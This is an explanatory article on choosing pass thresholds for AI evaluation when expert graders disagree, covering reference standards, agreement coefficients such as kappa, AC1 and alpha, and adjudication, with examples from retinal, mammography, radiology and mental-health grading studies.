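# Choosing pass thresholds for AI when expert judges disagree among themselves

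## What a pass threshold is and why expert disagreement makes it hard to set

A pass threshold is the test result an AI system must reach before anyone may use it for a stated purpose. A screening programme for diabetic eye disease, for example, might require software that reads photographs of the retina to flag at least 85% of the patients who need a specialist and to clear at least 80% of those who do not. To check whether the software meets this requirement, the programme has to know which patients needed a specialist. It usually gets this information from doctors who looked at the same photographs and did not all agree.

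The pass threshold determines which products reach patients. Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, describe an earlier American comparison of seven retinal systems from five companies. The systems caught between 51.0% and 85.9% of the patients who needed referral, and correctly cleared between 60.4% and 83.7% of the rest. The vendors had reported better results from their own tests. Cleland and colleagues want every programme to set its required performance in advance, and they expect the right balance between missed disease and false alarms to vary with the population, the country and the condition.

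### The terms

The reference standard is the set of answers that testers treat as correct when they score a system. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines it as the "best available method" for establishing whether a condition is present. This may be a laboratory test, a period of follow-up, or several methods combined under a fixed rule. In imaging, it is often a panel of experts. For *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, which tested software that looks for blood clots in the lungs, two consultant radiologists at a London hospital trust read 200 CT scans blind, and a third decided the cases where they disagreed.

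Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Suppose the FDA's worked example were about software that looks for clots in lung scans. Of 220 patients, 51 have a clot according to the reference standard and 169 do not. The software flags 44 of the 51, a sensitivity of 86.3%, and clears 168 of the 169, a specificity of 99.4%. Because only 51 patients have a clot, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from 74.3% to 93.2%, so a hospital that required 85% could not tell from these results whether the software meets that threshold.

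Many systems produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off that turns it into a yes or no. This cut-off is called the operating point. *SmartPlus*, for example, describes software that gives a continuous severity score for Plus disease, a swelling and twisting of the retinal vessels in premature infants that helps doctors decide whom to treat. Lowering the cut-off flags more infants, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The operating point is a setting inside the software, while the pass threshold is a performance requirement set by someone outside it. A vendor can meet almost any requirement for sensitivity alone by moving the operating point and accepting more false alarms, so a sensible pass threshold should include minimums for both sensitivity and specificity.

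All of these measures depend on the reference standard, which in much of medical imaging consists of opinions. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets used to test the accuracy of AI on eye images. Typically, experienced graders had labelled the same images that the software assessed. Of these datasets, 29 had one grader, 43 had two, and 41 had three or more. The studies did not specify the number of graders for the rest.

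Expert judges disagree a good deal. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall and 48% on borderline cases with abnormal but not cancerous cells. The paper itself studies HealthBench, a large test set in which physicians judge whether a chatbot's answer to a health question meets a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

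### Three causes of disagreement

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, trace faulty labels to five sources and argue that problems that look alike in the results often need different fixes. The causes of disagreement that matter most for setting a threshold are accidental errors, cases where the evidence does not settle the answer, and differences in the standards or values that experts apply.

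Slips are the ordinary mistakes people make in repetitive work. *Zones of (un)certainty* reports that annotators of medical data described a colleague forgetting their glasses, drifting into using the wrong label without noticing, and reaching a different decision on the same data two days later. Adding graders is a good remedy because accidental mistakes tend to fall on different cases, so the other graders outvote them. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021), six radiologists read 1,100 chest radiographs for six findings, and majority votes by panels of three were more reproducible than individual readings for every finding. However, a comparison among radiologists cannot show whether the panels were also right more often.

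If a photograph is too blurred to show the vessels, three graders who can only answer yes or no will still produce a majority, but it will be a majority of guesses. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed much more often when information was missing. They split on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% of cases with no marked uncertainty. The figure was 13.4%, almost the same as for the clear cases, when the medical question itself was unsettled but the case lacked no information. So graders can apparently agree on how to judge an answer to an unsettled medical question, provided they have the facts of the case.

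The remedy for cases like the blurred photograph is better data or, failing that, letting graders answer "uncertain". In *Does field of view matter?*, a study of Plus disease, experts graded severity from 1 to 5 and gave a 0 to images they could not assess. *Artificial intelligence for chordee measurement in hypospadias surgery* similarly proposes that analysts flag a case, instead of forcing a single label on it, when three blinded experts measure angles on photographs that differ by more than, say, 10 degrees. Such cases still belong in the test report, because the FDA warns that removing difficult cases makes a device look better than it will be in use.

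Careful experts with good evidence can still disagree because they apply different standards. *SmartPlus* attributes the wide variation in diagnoses of Plus disease mainly to experts using different cut-points on a continuous range of abnormality. Two doctors may see the same vessels, agree on which of two eyes is worse, and still disagree about whether either has the disease, because each uses a different cut-point.

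Psychiatrists can disagree about more than where to set the cut-point. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists with similar training to rate 360 AI-written replies to people describing mental health problems, using the same rubric. Their reliability coefficients, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach to practice. One prioritized safety, another prioritized keeping the patient engaged, and the third prioritized cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that neither averaging nor a larger pool of graders can resolve a disagreement like this. A larger pool would mostly show which approach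 is more common among the people recruited. Someone with the authority to decide needs to choose whose standard applies, and the grading instructions then need to state that decision.

In practice the causes of disagreement mix, and it is easy to treat the wrong one. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who took widespread disagreement for carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, when the task was more likely at fault. Giving a grader the same case twice helps distinguish the causes, because a slip will often disappear on the second reading while a settled standard should remain. No physician in HealthBench graded a case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate momentary inconsistency from stable differences of judgement about particular cases. They could show that how strict each physician is overall matters little there, because the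 physician's identity accounts for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Among the three psychiatrists, by contrast, consistent gaps reached 1.69 points on a five-point scale. The mix of causes has to be worked out for each task, and even with HealthBench's plentiful data, most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

### What score should an AI need?

Suppose every case has a correct answer, yes or no, and each grader gives it 90% of the time. Suppose also that errors are independent, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one grader's mistake makes another's no more likely. Two graders will both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both be wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82% of cases and disagree on 18%.

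*Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings* (Lehner, 2015) gives the general formula. If each grader is right with probability *p*, there are *N* possible answers and all wrong answers are equally likely, two graders agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)²/(*N* − 1). With *p* = 0.9 and *N* = 2, this gives the 82%. Some of that agreement would arise even between people who guessed, and chance-corrected measures try to subtract it. *Automated diagnosis of plus disease in retinopathy of prematurity* reports a similar figure for real experts, an average agreement of 79%. But real cases differ in difficulty and real graders share blind spots, and Lehner's simulations show that most such departures from the formula's assumptions raise agreement without making anyone more accurate.

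One could defend several scores as the threshold an AI must reach before it may do these graders' work. The argument for 82% is that nobody should ask a machine to agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. Evaluators do reason this way. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, HealthBench compared an automated grader's agreement with physicians to the physicians' agreement among themselves, and found both between 55% and 75%. One could equally defend 90%, since that is how often an expert is right. A hospital that wants a real improvement before it changes how it works could defend 95%, which would halve the experts' errors.

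What an AI must do to reach each of these three numbers depends on who supplies the answers, so they are not simply lenient, middling and strict versions of one requirement. If the AI is right on a share *a* of cases and errs independently of the grader, it will agree with that grader on 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*) of them.

| Required score | Scored against the true answers | Scored against one grader who is right 90% of the time |
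|---|---|---|
| 82% | The AI may err on 18 cases in 100, nearly twice an expert's rate | The AI must be right on 90%, as an expert is |
| 90% | The AI may err on 10 in 100, as an expert does | The AI must be right every time |
| 95% | The AI may err on 5 in 100, half an expert's rate | Impossible, unless the AI shares some of the grader's mistakes |

An auditor who reads "the system must score 90%" can't tell whether this describes a system as good as the experts or one that never makes mistakes.

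A single percentage also doesn't show which kinds of error the software makes. If 5% of the people in a screening programme have the disease, software that always answers "no" will match the true answer 95% of the time but miss every case. The FDA discourages relying on overall agreement alone because it can be high even when agreement on the positive or negative cases is very low.

### Accuracy or agreement

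Part of the confusion comes from using the word "accuracy" for both columns of the table. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021) argue for keeping the two apart. They define a reference standard as either a widely accepted gold standard or, where none exists, a proxy that correlates highly with patient outcomes. In their view, researchers may compare an AI with something weaker, but should then report agreement with a comparative method instead of "accuracy", "sensitivity" and "specificity".

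The FDA had set the same rule for diagnostic tests in 2007. The company does the same arithmetic but reports "positive percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and "negative percent agreement" instead of specificity. The FDA's reason is that two tests can agree well and both be poor. Borgohain and Mariathas report a calculation by Chen and colleagues that when the process for producing the answers gives the same result only 70% of the time, an AI's agreement with those answers can be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

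The rule is hard to apply because professional opinion decides what counts as a reference standard. The FDA accepts one constructed by an expert panel, preferably before any specimens are collected and always independently of the new test's results. A retinal panel's labels might qualify while similar labels in another specialty would not, and labels that qualify can still contain the panel's mistakes. Some cases are clear, though. A commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a study of AI software for X-rays of cats and dogs, points out that the researchers took the readers' majority opinion as the truth and counted the AI among the readers, so the software helped set the standard it was judged against. Calling the result agreement would not have fixed that design, but it would have discouraged anyone from reading the shortfall from 100% as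 an error rate.

### From disagreement to a number

A pass threshold can be a fixed number, a comparison with human experts, or a limit on harm. The steps are much the same in each case. The evaluators first measure how far the experts disagree and look into why. They then build a reference standard that individual experts' mistakes will distort as little as possible. Next, they measure the experts' error rate against that standard, on the same cases the AI will face, to see what current practice achieves. It makes sense to test whether the AI can take an expert's place only after these steps, and the evaluators should choose the number it must meet before seeing its result. If the AI may be better than its graders, they also need evidence that does not rest on the graders' unaided opinion. Release can then proceed in stages, and the threshold can be revised as outcomes come in.

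## Measuring how far the experts disagree

To measure disagreement, the evaluators run a pilot in which at least two experts grade the same cases without seeing each other's answers. They then summarise how consistently the experts gave the same answers, using a coefficient of inter-rater reliability. Several coefficients are in common use, and they can give very different values for the same grades. To interpret a statement like "reliability was 0.6", the reader needs to know which coefficient was used and what mix of cases the experts graded.

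### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of cases on which two graders give the same answer. It is easy to understand, and every report should include it. But graders who give one answer nearly all the time will agree often, even if they cannot tell a good case from a bad one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a monograph on AI systems that write software, gives the extreme example of two graders who pass every item and so agree 100% of the time, though their grades are useless.

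Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that the graders' habits would produce by themselves:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each grader gave each answer at their usual rate without looking at the cases. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than this kind of guessing, and a negative value means worse agreement than guessing.

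In Jarmak's worked example, two graders each pass 90 of 100 items. They both pass 85, both fail 5 and differ on the remaining 10, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. Two graders who each passed 90% of items at random would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so *p*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44.

Now suppose the graders still differ on 10 items, but each passes 50 and fails 50. By guessing at those rates, they would agree on 25% + 25% = 50% of items, so kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. Kappa has nearly doubled, although the graders disagree as often as before. For a given percent agreement, kappa falls as one answer becomes more common, which is called the prevalence effect.

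The lower kappa makes some sense, because the lopsided set gives much weaker evidence that these graders can recognise a failure. At least one grader failed 15 items in that set, but both failed only 5 of them. In the balanced set, at least one grader failed 55 items, and both failed 45 of them. The lopsided set's kappa is also less precise. By the usual large-sample approximation, the 95% confidence interval around 0.44 runs from about 0.12 to 0.77, compared with 0.68 to 0.92 around 0.80. If both graders pass every item, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

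Kappas from sets with different mixes of cases are therefore not comparable. It is easy to make this mistake with AI tests, because evaluators often add diseased cases to a test set so that it contains enough of them. Experts will tend to get a higher kappa on that set than on an ordinary day's patients, even though they are no more consistent.

### Gwet's AC1 and the breast-screening study

Some statisticians keep kappa's formula and change the estimate of chance agreement. For yes-or-no answers, Gwet's AC1 sets it at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers. The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, fixes it at one half, which reduces the formula to 2*p*ₒ − 1. The two sets of 100 items then look like this:

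| Measure | Each grader passes 90 of 100 | Each grader passes 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

AC1 also changes with prevalence, but in the opposite direction from kappa. The two graders who pass everything get a perfect score of 1 on both AC1 and PABAK, while kappa is undefined for them.

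*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) compares these measures on real screening decisions. Its data cover 401,682 women screened at 22 centres in the English NHS breast screening programme between 2012 and 2014. Two readers from a pool of 192 independently decided whether to recall each woman for further tests. A first screening is harder to read because the readers have no earlier mammogram for comparison.

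| | First screening | Later screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 86,287 | 315,395 |
| Share recalled in the end | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| Percent agreement | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| PABAK | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Kappa did not show the difference between the harder and the easier task, because recalls were also rarer at later screenings, which lowered kappa. Among first screenings, readers agreed on 89.8% of the women who turned out to have cancer and 93.6% of those who did not, yet kappa was higher for the women with cancer (0.79) than for the others (0.59). Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa is unsuitable for screening and for any comparison in which prevalence varies, and they recommend the other three measures.

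Their advice is right for comparing groups, but the high coefficients are also easy to misread. Their tables show that when the first reader recalled a woman, the second reader did the same 63% of the time at first screenings and 61% at later ones. Nearly all the extra agreement at later screenings came from women whom neither reader wanted to recall. Readers were no more consistent about whom to recall, and an AI system that takes over one of the readings will have to make that decision. For yes-or-no answers, it therefore makes sense to publish the full two-by-two table and give the agreement on "yes" and on "no" separately, next to whichever coefficient the evaluators prefer.

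The study also compared pairs of readers by how often they recall women. Agreement was highest when both readers had low recall rates and lowest when both had high ones. Quinn and colleagues infer that readers who recall many women differ in which extra women they recall. If so, two experts who are equally strict overall can still disagree about individual patients, and comparing their averages would not reveal the disagreement.

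### Ordered scales and larger panels

Many grading tasks use an ordered scale, but plain kappa treats a disagreement between "fail" and "partial" as being as serious as one between "fail" and "pass". Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, with each disagreement weighted by its size. With the common quadratic weights, a gap of one step counts 1, two steps count 4 and three steps count 9.

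In *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark that grades chatbots' answers as fail, partial or pass, the majority of the human graders matched an AI judge (a language model used as a grader) on 29 of 45 items. They were one step apart on 13 and two steps apart on 3. Under quadratic weights, the one-step disagreements add 13 to the weighted total and the two-step disagreements add 12, so both affect the coefficient about equally.

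Weighted kappa is suitable when small disagreements do less harm than large ones. If treatment starts at a particular grade, a one-step disagreement across that cutoff may matter more than a two-step disagreement elsewhere on the scale. The evaluators should then convert each grade to yes or no at the cutoff and measure agreement on the converted grades.

Cohen's kappa and its weighted form compare two graders, and Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to a panel. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders and with ordered or numerical scales as well as plain categories. It also allows for missing grades, so it suits projects in which busy experts each grade only part of the set. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the grades were shuffled among the cases. Prevalence affects alpha as it does kappa, and on the two sets of 100 items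 above alpha is 0.45 and 0.80.

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) uses Fleiss's and Cohen's kappa to measure disagreement among experts and among models trained on their ratings. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital rated the same 60 patient records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). Each record held six values, including heart rate, blood pressure and drug doses. Fleiss's kappa on the Glasgow data was 0.383. The researchers trained one model on each consultant's ratings and ran all eleven on 2,600 records from a different intensive-care dataset. Half of these records came from the last hour before a patient left the unit alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died.

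The eleven models agreed poorly. The average kappa between pairs was 0.255, with a range from −0.01 to 0.48. They agreed less about patients about to leave (Fleiss's kappa 0.174) than about those about to die (0.267). One consultant's model put 1,070 of the 1,300 departing patients in category A, and another's put only 156 there. A hospital that hired a single consultant to label its data could have ended up with either model. Sixty records is little to train on, so some of this spread must come from the models rather than the doctors. Sylolypavan and colleagues list the small training set among the possible reasons for the models' poor performance.

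A model trained on the majority vote of all eleven consultants was right on about 25% of the outside records, worse than six of the eleven individual models. Limiting the vote to consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce well raised the figure to 44%. The researchers read this as evidence that evaluators should check whether each expert applies a consistent rule before pooling the answers. The check is useful but favours experts with simple rules, which can be consistently wrong.

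### The intraclass correlation and the mental-health study

The usual coefficient for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the cases. The rest comes from differences between graders and from inconsistency. A report should state which form of ICC it gives, because one grader's score can be far less reliable than a panel's average.

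Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI-written replies on eight criteria for Jafari and colleagues. For all criteria together, the single-grader ICC was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies. The ICC for the average of all three psychiatrists was 0.525. Agreement varied widely by criterion, with an ICC of 0.295 for "active listening", 0.186 for severity of harm, 0.161 for likelihood of harm, and 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which concerns how clear a reply is about the limits of an AI.

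Reliability was therefore lower for the harm ratings than for the ratings of whether a reply sounded attentive. Part of this difference may come from the ICC itself, which is low when the cases are much alike, even if the graders' scores are close together. One psychiatrist's harm ratings averaged more than 4.7 on a five-point scale, which leaves little room for variation.

The average spread of the ratings, in points on the scale, does not have this problem. It was highest for replies that might reinforce hallucinations, at 0.602. It was 0.598 for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for those that risked supporting self-harm, and 0.461 for replies about attention deficit disorder. So the psychiatrists disagreed more where a bad reply could do the most harm, although the gap between the suicide and attention deficit disorder replies was small, at 0.14 points (confidence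 interval 0.02 to 0.26).

The panel clearly disagreed on the boundaries criterion. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which means the panel agreed less than if their grades had been shuffled at random. A negative value like this is a strong sign that the graders are applying different rules.

### Where the cut-offs come from

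Most papers label their coefficient with a word, usually from a 1977 article by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. On their scale, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Quinn and colleagues call these labels arbitrary, and the labels do change from scale to scale. Sylolypavan and colleagues use two scales in one paper, so they call a Fleiss's kappa of 0.236 "fair" agreement but a Cohen's kappa of 0.255 "minimal". The breast-screening kappa of 0.62 would be "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale and "moderate" on the one Sylolypavan and colleagues use for Cohen's kappa.

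Two other familiar thresholds come from Klaus Krippendorff's work on content analysis, in which researchers sort texts into categories. He advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between 0.67 and 0.80. For the ICC, psychologists often follow Domenic Cicchetti's 1994 guidelines for psychological tests, which set cutoffs at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.75. These are all rules of thumb from particular research communities and aren't based on the harm that a wrong label does to a patient.

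A fixed cut-off for kappa is especially hard to defend because kappa varies with prevalence. Two graders who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 82% of cases whatever the prevalence. Their kappa is 0.64 ("substantial") if half the cases have the disease, but 0.39 ("fair") if one in ten does.

Sampling error is another reason for caution. The human graders in *ProactBench* reached an alpha of 0.69, just above Krippendorff's lower limit, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.76. A different sample of items could easily have put their alpha below the limit. Jarmak concludes that no universal kappa threshold exists, and that the acceptable level depends on the decision, how many categories there are and how common each one is, and the consequences of disagreement.

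### Agreement is not accuracy

Two graders can agree and both be wrong. In the NHS study, 1,279 women at a first screening had a cancer that doctors found at that screening, at the next one or in between. Both readers had decided against recalling 461 of these women (36%). At later screenings, the same was true of 2,464 of the 5,577 women with cancer (44%). All of these decisions count as agreement. The percentages are not miss rates, because screenings are about three years apart and some of the cancers will not have been visible, or will not have existed, at the time. But no agreement coefficient could separate the tumours that both readers overlooked from those that nobody could have seen.

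Graders who share habits also tend to agree with each other. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026), two people and five language models judged 90 items, deciding whether later astronomy papers had answered a research question. The two people worked blind and reached a kappa of only 0.17 with each other. The most advanced models reached 0.60 among themselves, but only 0.17 to 0.26 with the professional annotator. Comparing only the models with each other would have made the grading look much more reliable than comparing the two people did.

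Disagreement puts a lower limit on error. When two graders give different answers to a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 18% of cases, their error rates must add up to at least 18%, so they average at least 9%. The true average may be much higher, because cases that both graders got wrong do not show up as disagreements. A pilot can therefore show that experts are too inconsistent to serve as a standard, but it cannot show that they are accurate enough.

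### More cases or more graders per case

A project that can pay for 1,000 grades could have one expert grade each of 1,000 cases or ten experts grade each of 100. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a Google Research article, argues that the usual one to five graders per case is often too few. The underlying paper, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), used simulations fitted to five sets of human grades, mostly of subjective qualities such as whether a comment is toxic. In each simulation, one artificial model answered just as the human graders did and another was slightly worse. The researchers looked for the smallest number of grades needed to tell the two apart reliably.

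The best balance between more cases and more graders per case depended on the scoring method. If a model only had to match the majority answer, one or very few graders per case generally worked best, and money was better spent on more cases. If the score compared the whole spread of human answers with the model's, more than ten graders per case usually worked best. With the right balance, about 1,000 grades in total were enough for at least one scoring method on every dataset.

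Real graders judge many cases each, and a strict grader is strict on all of them, so 1,000 grades from 20 people carry less information than 1,000 grades from 1,000 people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in a follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. For a set of social media comments, the number of grades needed to compare two models on majority-vote accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. For a score based on the average gap between the two sets of answers, the best number of graders per comment rose from 9 to 20.

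A hospital would need to adapt these results before using them. They concern telling two models apart, and Pandita and colleagues did not check their 2025 recommendations on newly collected data. In one of their simulations, the best way to use 1,000 grades was to have 120 people grade each comment, which covers only about eight comments. That may be enough to detect a model that is slightly worse on every comment, as the simulated one was, but real systems tend to fail on particular kinds of case, and only a wide range of cases will reveal those failures. Also, hardly anyone can pay 20 radiologists to grade each scan.

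A reasonable compromise is to use as many experts as possible on a small pilot, to learn how and where they disagree, and then to grade a much larger set with fewer experts per case. The pilot should contain plenty of hard cases. Jarmak describes a stream of work in which 950 of every 1,000 items are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 are defective. A random sample of 100 would include about two defects, too few to show how graders handle them. Drawing 40 items of each kind solves this, provided the evaluators reweight the results to the real proportions before reporting an overall figure.

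### Going on, rewriting the instructions or choosing a standard

The evaluators can go on to build a reference standard when the remaining disagreement is small compared with the difference the pass threshold has to detect. If single experts disagree on 18% of cases, for example, one expert's labels cannot support a threshold that depends on the difference between 85% and 90%, though a panel's labels might. The evaluators should check each criterion separately, because a pooled coefficient can hide a criterion on which the experts barely agree. They should also check whether one grader is stricter more often than the other. In the example with 100 items, each grader was stricter on five, as we would expect from slips and borderline cases.

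If the graders read the categories differently, the instructions need rewriting. Jarmak recommends a cycle in which experts grade the same sample independently, examine their disagreements, revise the definitions and repeat the process on fresh cases, because people who have just discussed an item will agree about it whether or not the new wording is clearer. Jarmak cites a team of six annotators who repeated this cycle until their kappa reached 0.88. In Mao, the categories for the astronomy questions needed rewriting because two careful people could not apply ones such as "partially addressed" consistently. The paper concludes that the categories had failed and that it makes no sense to score any judge, human or machine, against them.

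Rewriting a question can raise agreement just by making the question easier and less relevant. Graders would agree almost perfectly on whether a reply to a suicidal person contains a helpline number, but a reply can contain the number and still be harmful.

When experts disagree about values, the gaps between their scores run mostly one way and persist after training, and each grader can explain the rule they followed. Among the psychiatrists, the most lenient gave a higher score than the strictest in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%. The difference remained after a 90-minute training session with practice ratings. Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer training or adjudication (settling differences by discussion or deferring to a further expert) would do better, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible view of good practice. Their evidence comes from a single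 panel of three who rated each reply once, and they present it as proof that such disagreement exists, not as an estimate of how common it is.

New instructions could have made these psychiatrists consistent on the boundaries criterion. The strictest psychiatrist wanted each reply to state that it came from an AI and not from a professional, which anyone can check. But adding that rule to the instructions would have decided the dispute in that psychiatrist's favour, and the person who drafts a grading form seldom has the authority to do that.

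Adding graders would not resolve the disagreement either. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, using about 32 psychiatrists would raise the ICC on boundaries from 0.087 to a respectable 0.75, but the stable average would still combine incompatible standards. The most lenient psychiatrist gave the replies an average of 3.8 on this criterion and the strictest gave them 2.1, so a system that needed an average of 3 would pass under one standard and fail under the other. Whoever sets the threshold could avoid choosing between the two standards by requiring the system to pass under both.

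## Building a reference standard from fallible experts

Experts who work to the same standard still make mistakes, so evaluators need a reference standard that is more reliable than any one expert. An external test, such as a biopsy, is usually the best choice. Where none exists, the experts can discuss their disagreements or vote, or a statistical model can estimate the right answers from their grades. For questions without a single right answer, evaluators can keep all the experts' opinions. The better methods tend to cost more per case, so it often makes sense to use the best one on a small part of the data and a cheaper one on the rest.

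### External tests

A biopsy can show whether a mole was cancerous, a CT scan can confirm a nodule that a radiologist suspected on a chest X-ray, and follow-up can show which patients fell ill. These results do not depend on how anyone read the original image, so they can expose mistakes that all the readers made.

External tests also have errors. Histopathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope, reaches only moderate agreement in dermatology, according to *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025), although dermatologists treat it as definitive.

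A more serious problem is that doctors mostly biopsy what looks suspicious. Suppose 100 patients have a melanoma and their doctors notice and biopsy 80. A test set built from biopsies will contain only those 80. The doctors will appear to have caught every melanoma, and an AI that could find the other 20 will get no credit. Following patients over time helps because missed cancers tend to be diagnosed later, but this can take years, and some of the cancers that appear will have started after the image was taken.

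An external test is useful even if only about 100 cases have one. Comparing the experts' answers with the test results gives a direct estimate of the experts' error rate. Ideally, the evaluators would choose these cases at random, since cases that doctors sent for further tests are not typical.

### Adjudication

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured what adjudication adds to independent grading. Three retina specialists each graded 1,813 photographs for diabetic retinopathy on a five-step scale, then discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus.

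By that consensus, 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. Each specialist working alone had found between 74% and 82% of these, and a majority vote of their original grades found 185 (88.1%). The vote had graded 22 of the 25 it missed as "no retinopathy". Overall, the discussion raised the grade of 97 photographs above the majority's and lowered the grade of 16.

Many of the errors were ones a colleague can point out. One specialist reviewed 193 photographs where the consensus differed from the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists. In 69 of them the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the vessel walls, and another 39 involved confusion over marks left by dust or the lens. The discussion also showed that some of the retina specialists had been using a different rule for swelling at the centre of the retina. Krause and colleagues excluded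 the specialists' independent grades for that condition from the later analyses.

However, the specialists found that the official definitions left some cases unclear, and they agreed on more precise ones as they went. Some of the cases that the vote "missed" may therefore reflect a new definition rather than an overlooked lesion. The specialists said they had worked more precisely than in everyday practice, and nobody checked their consensus against an external test. Discussion also could not correct an error that all three had made in the same way, because they only discussed photographs on which they differed.

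The choice of reference standard changed how the AI's progress looked. Krause and colleagues scored three versions of their software by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the software gives a random diseased eye a higher score than a random eye without the disease. The software is only of historical interest now, but the comparison is still useful:

| Version | AUC against majority vote | AUC against adjudicated consensus |
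|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final, with all improvements | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The last round of improvements added only 0.008 when judged by the majority vote, but 0.026 when judged by the consensus. Part of the larger gain may have come from matching the specialists' conventions, since the developers had tuned the final version on other photographs that retina specialists had adjudicated.

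Adjudication takes a lot of expert time. Krause and colleagues used it for 3,737 photographs in their tuning set and relied on less time-consuming grades for the 1.7 million in their training set. For an evaluator, that time is best spent on the test set, because errors there directly affect the score that decides whether the AI passes.

### Different panels for different findings

In a study by Duggan and colleagues, two separate panels of three radiologists read each of 1,100 chest radiographs and resolved disagreements within each panel online. Panel members saw each other's labels and comments but not names, so a senior colleague could not dominate. Two rounds of discussion settled 88% of the disagreements, and a majority vote settled the rest.

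The researchers then used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the two panels agreed with each other. They tested three ways of combining a panel's readings and compared the results with the agreement between single readers, one from each panel. Under the "any reader" rule, a finding counts as present if at least one of a panel's three readers saw it.

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any reader | After discussion |
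|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Cloudy area (airspace opacity) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Fractures are easy to miss but easy to confirm, so once one reader pointed one out, the others generally accepted it. For fractures, the any-reader rule did as well as discussion and took no extra time. It did badly for cloudy areas, where the readers could all see the shadow but disagreed about what to call it. Discussion helped most with oedema, where the readers had to decide how much fluid should count.

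Duggan and colleagues recommend the any-reader rule for findings that are hard to spot, and clear definitions plus discussion for findings that depend on a cut-off. For ambiguous shadows and nodules, they suggest that a majority vote may be enough, but that a different kind of scan may be necessary. The advice is sensible, but they had no CT scans to check which readers were right, and the any-reader rule will also count any single reader's false alarm as a finding.

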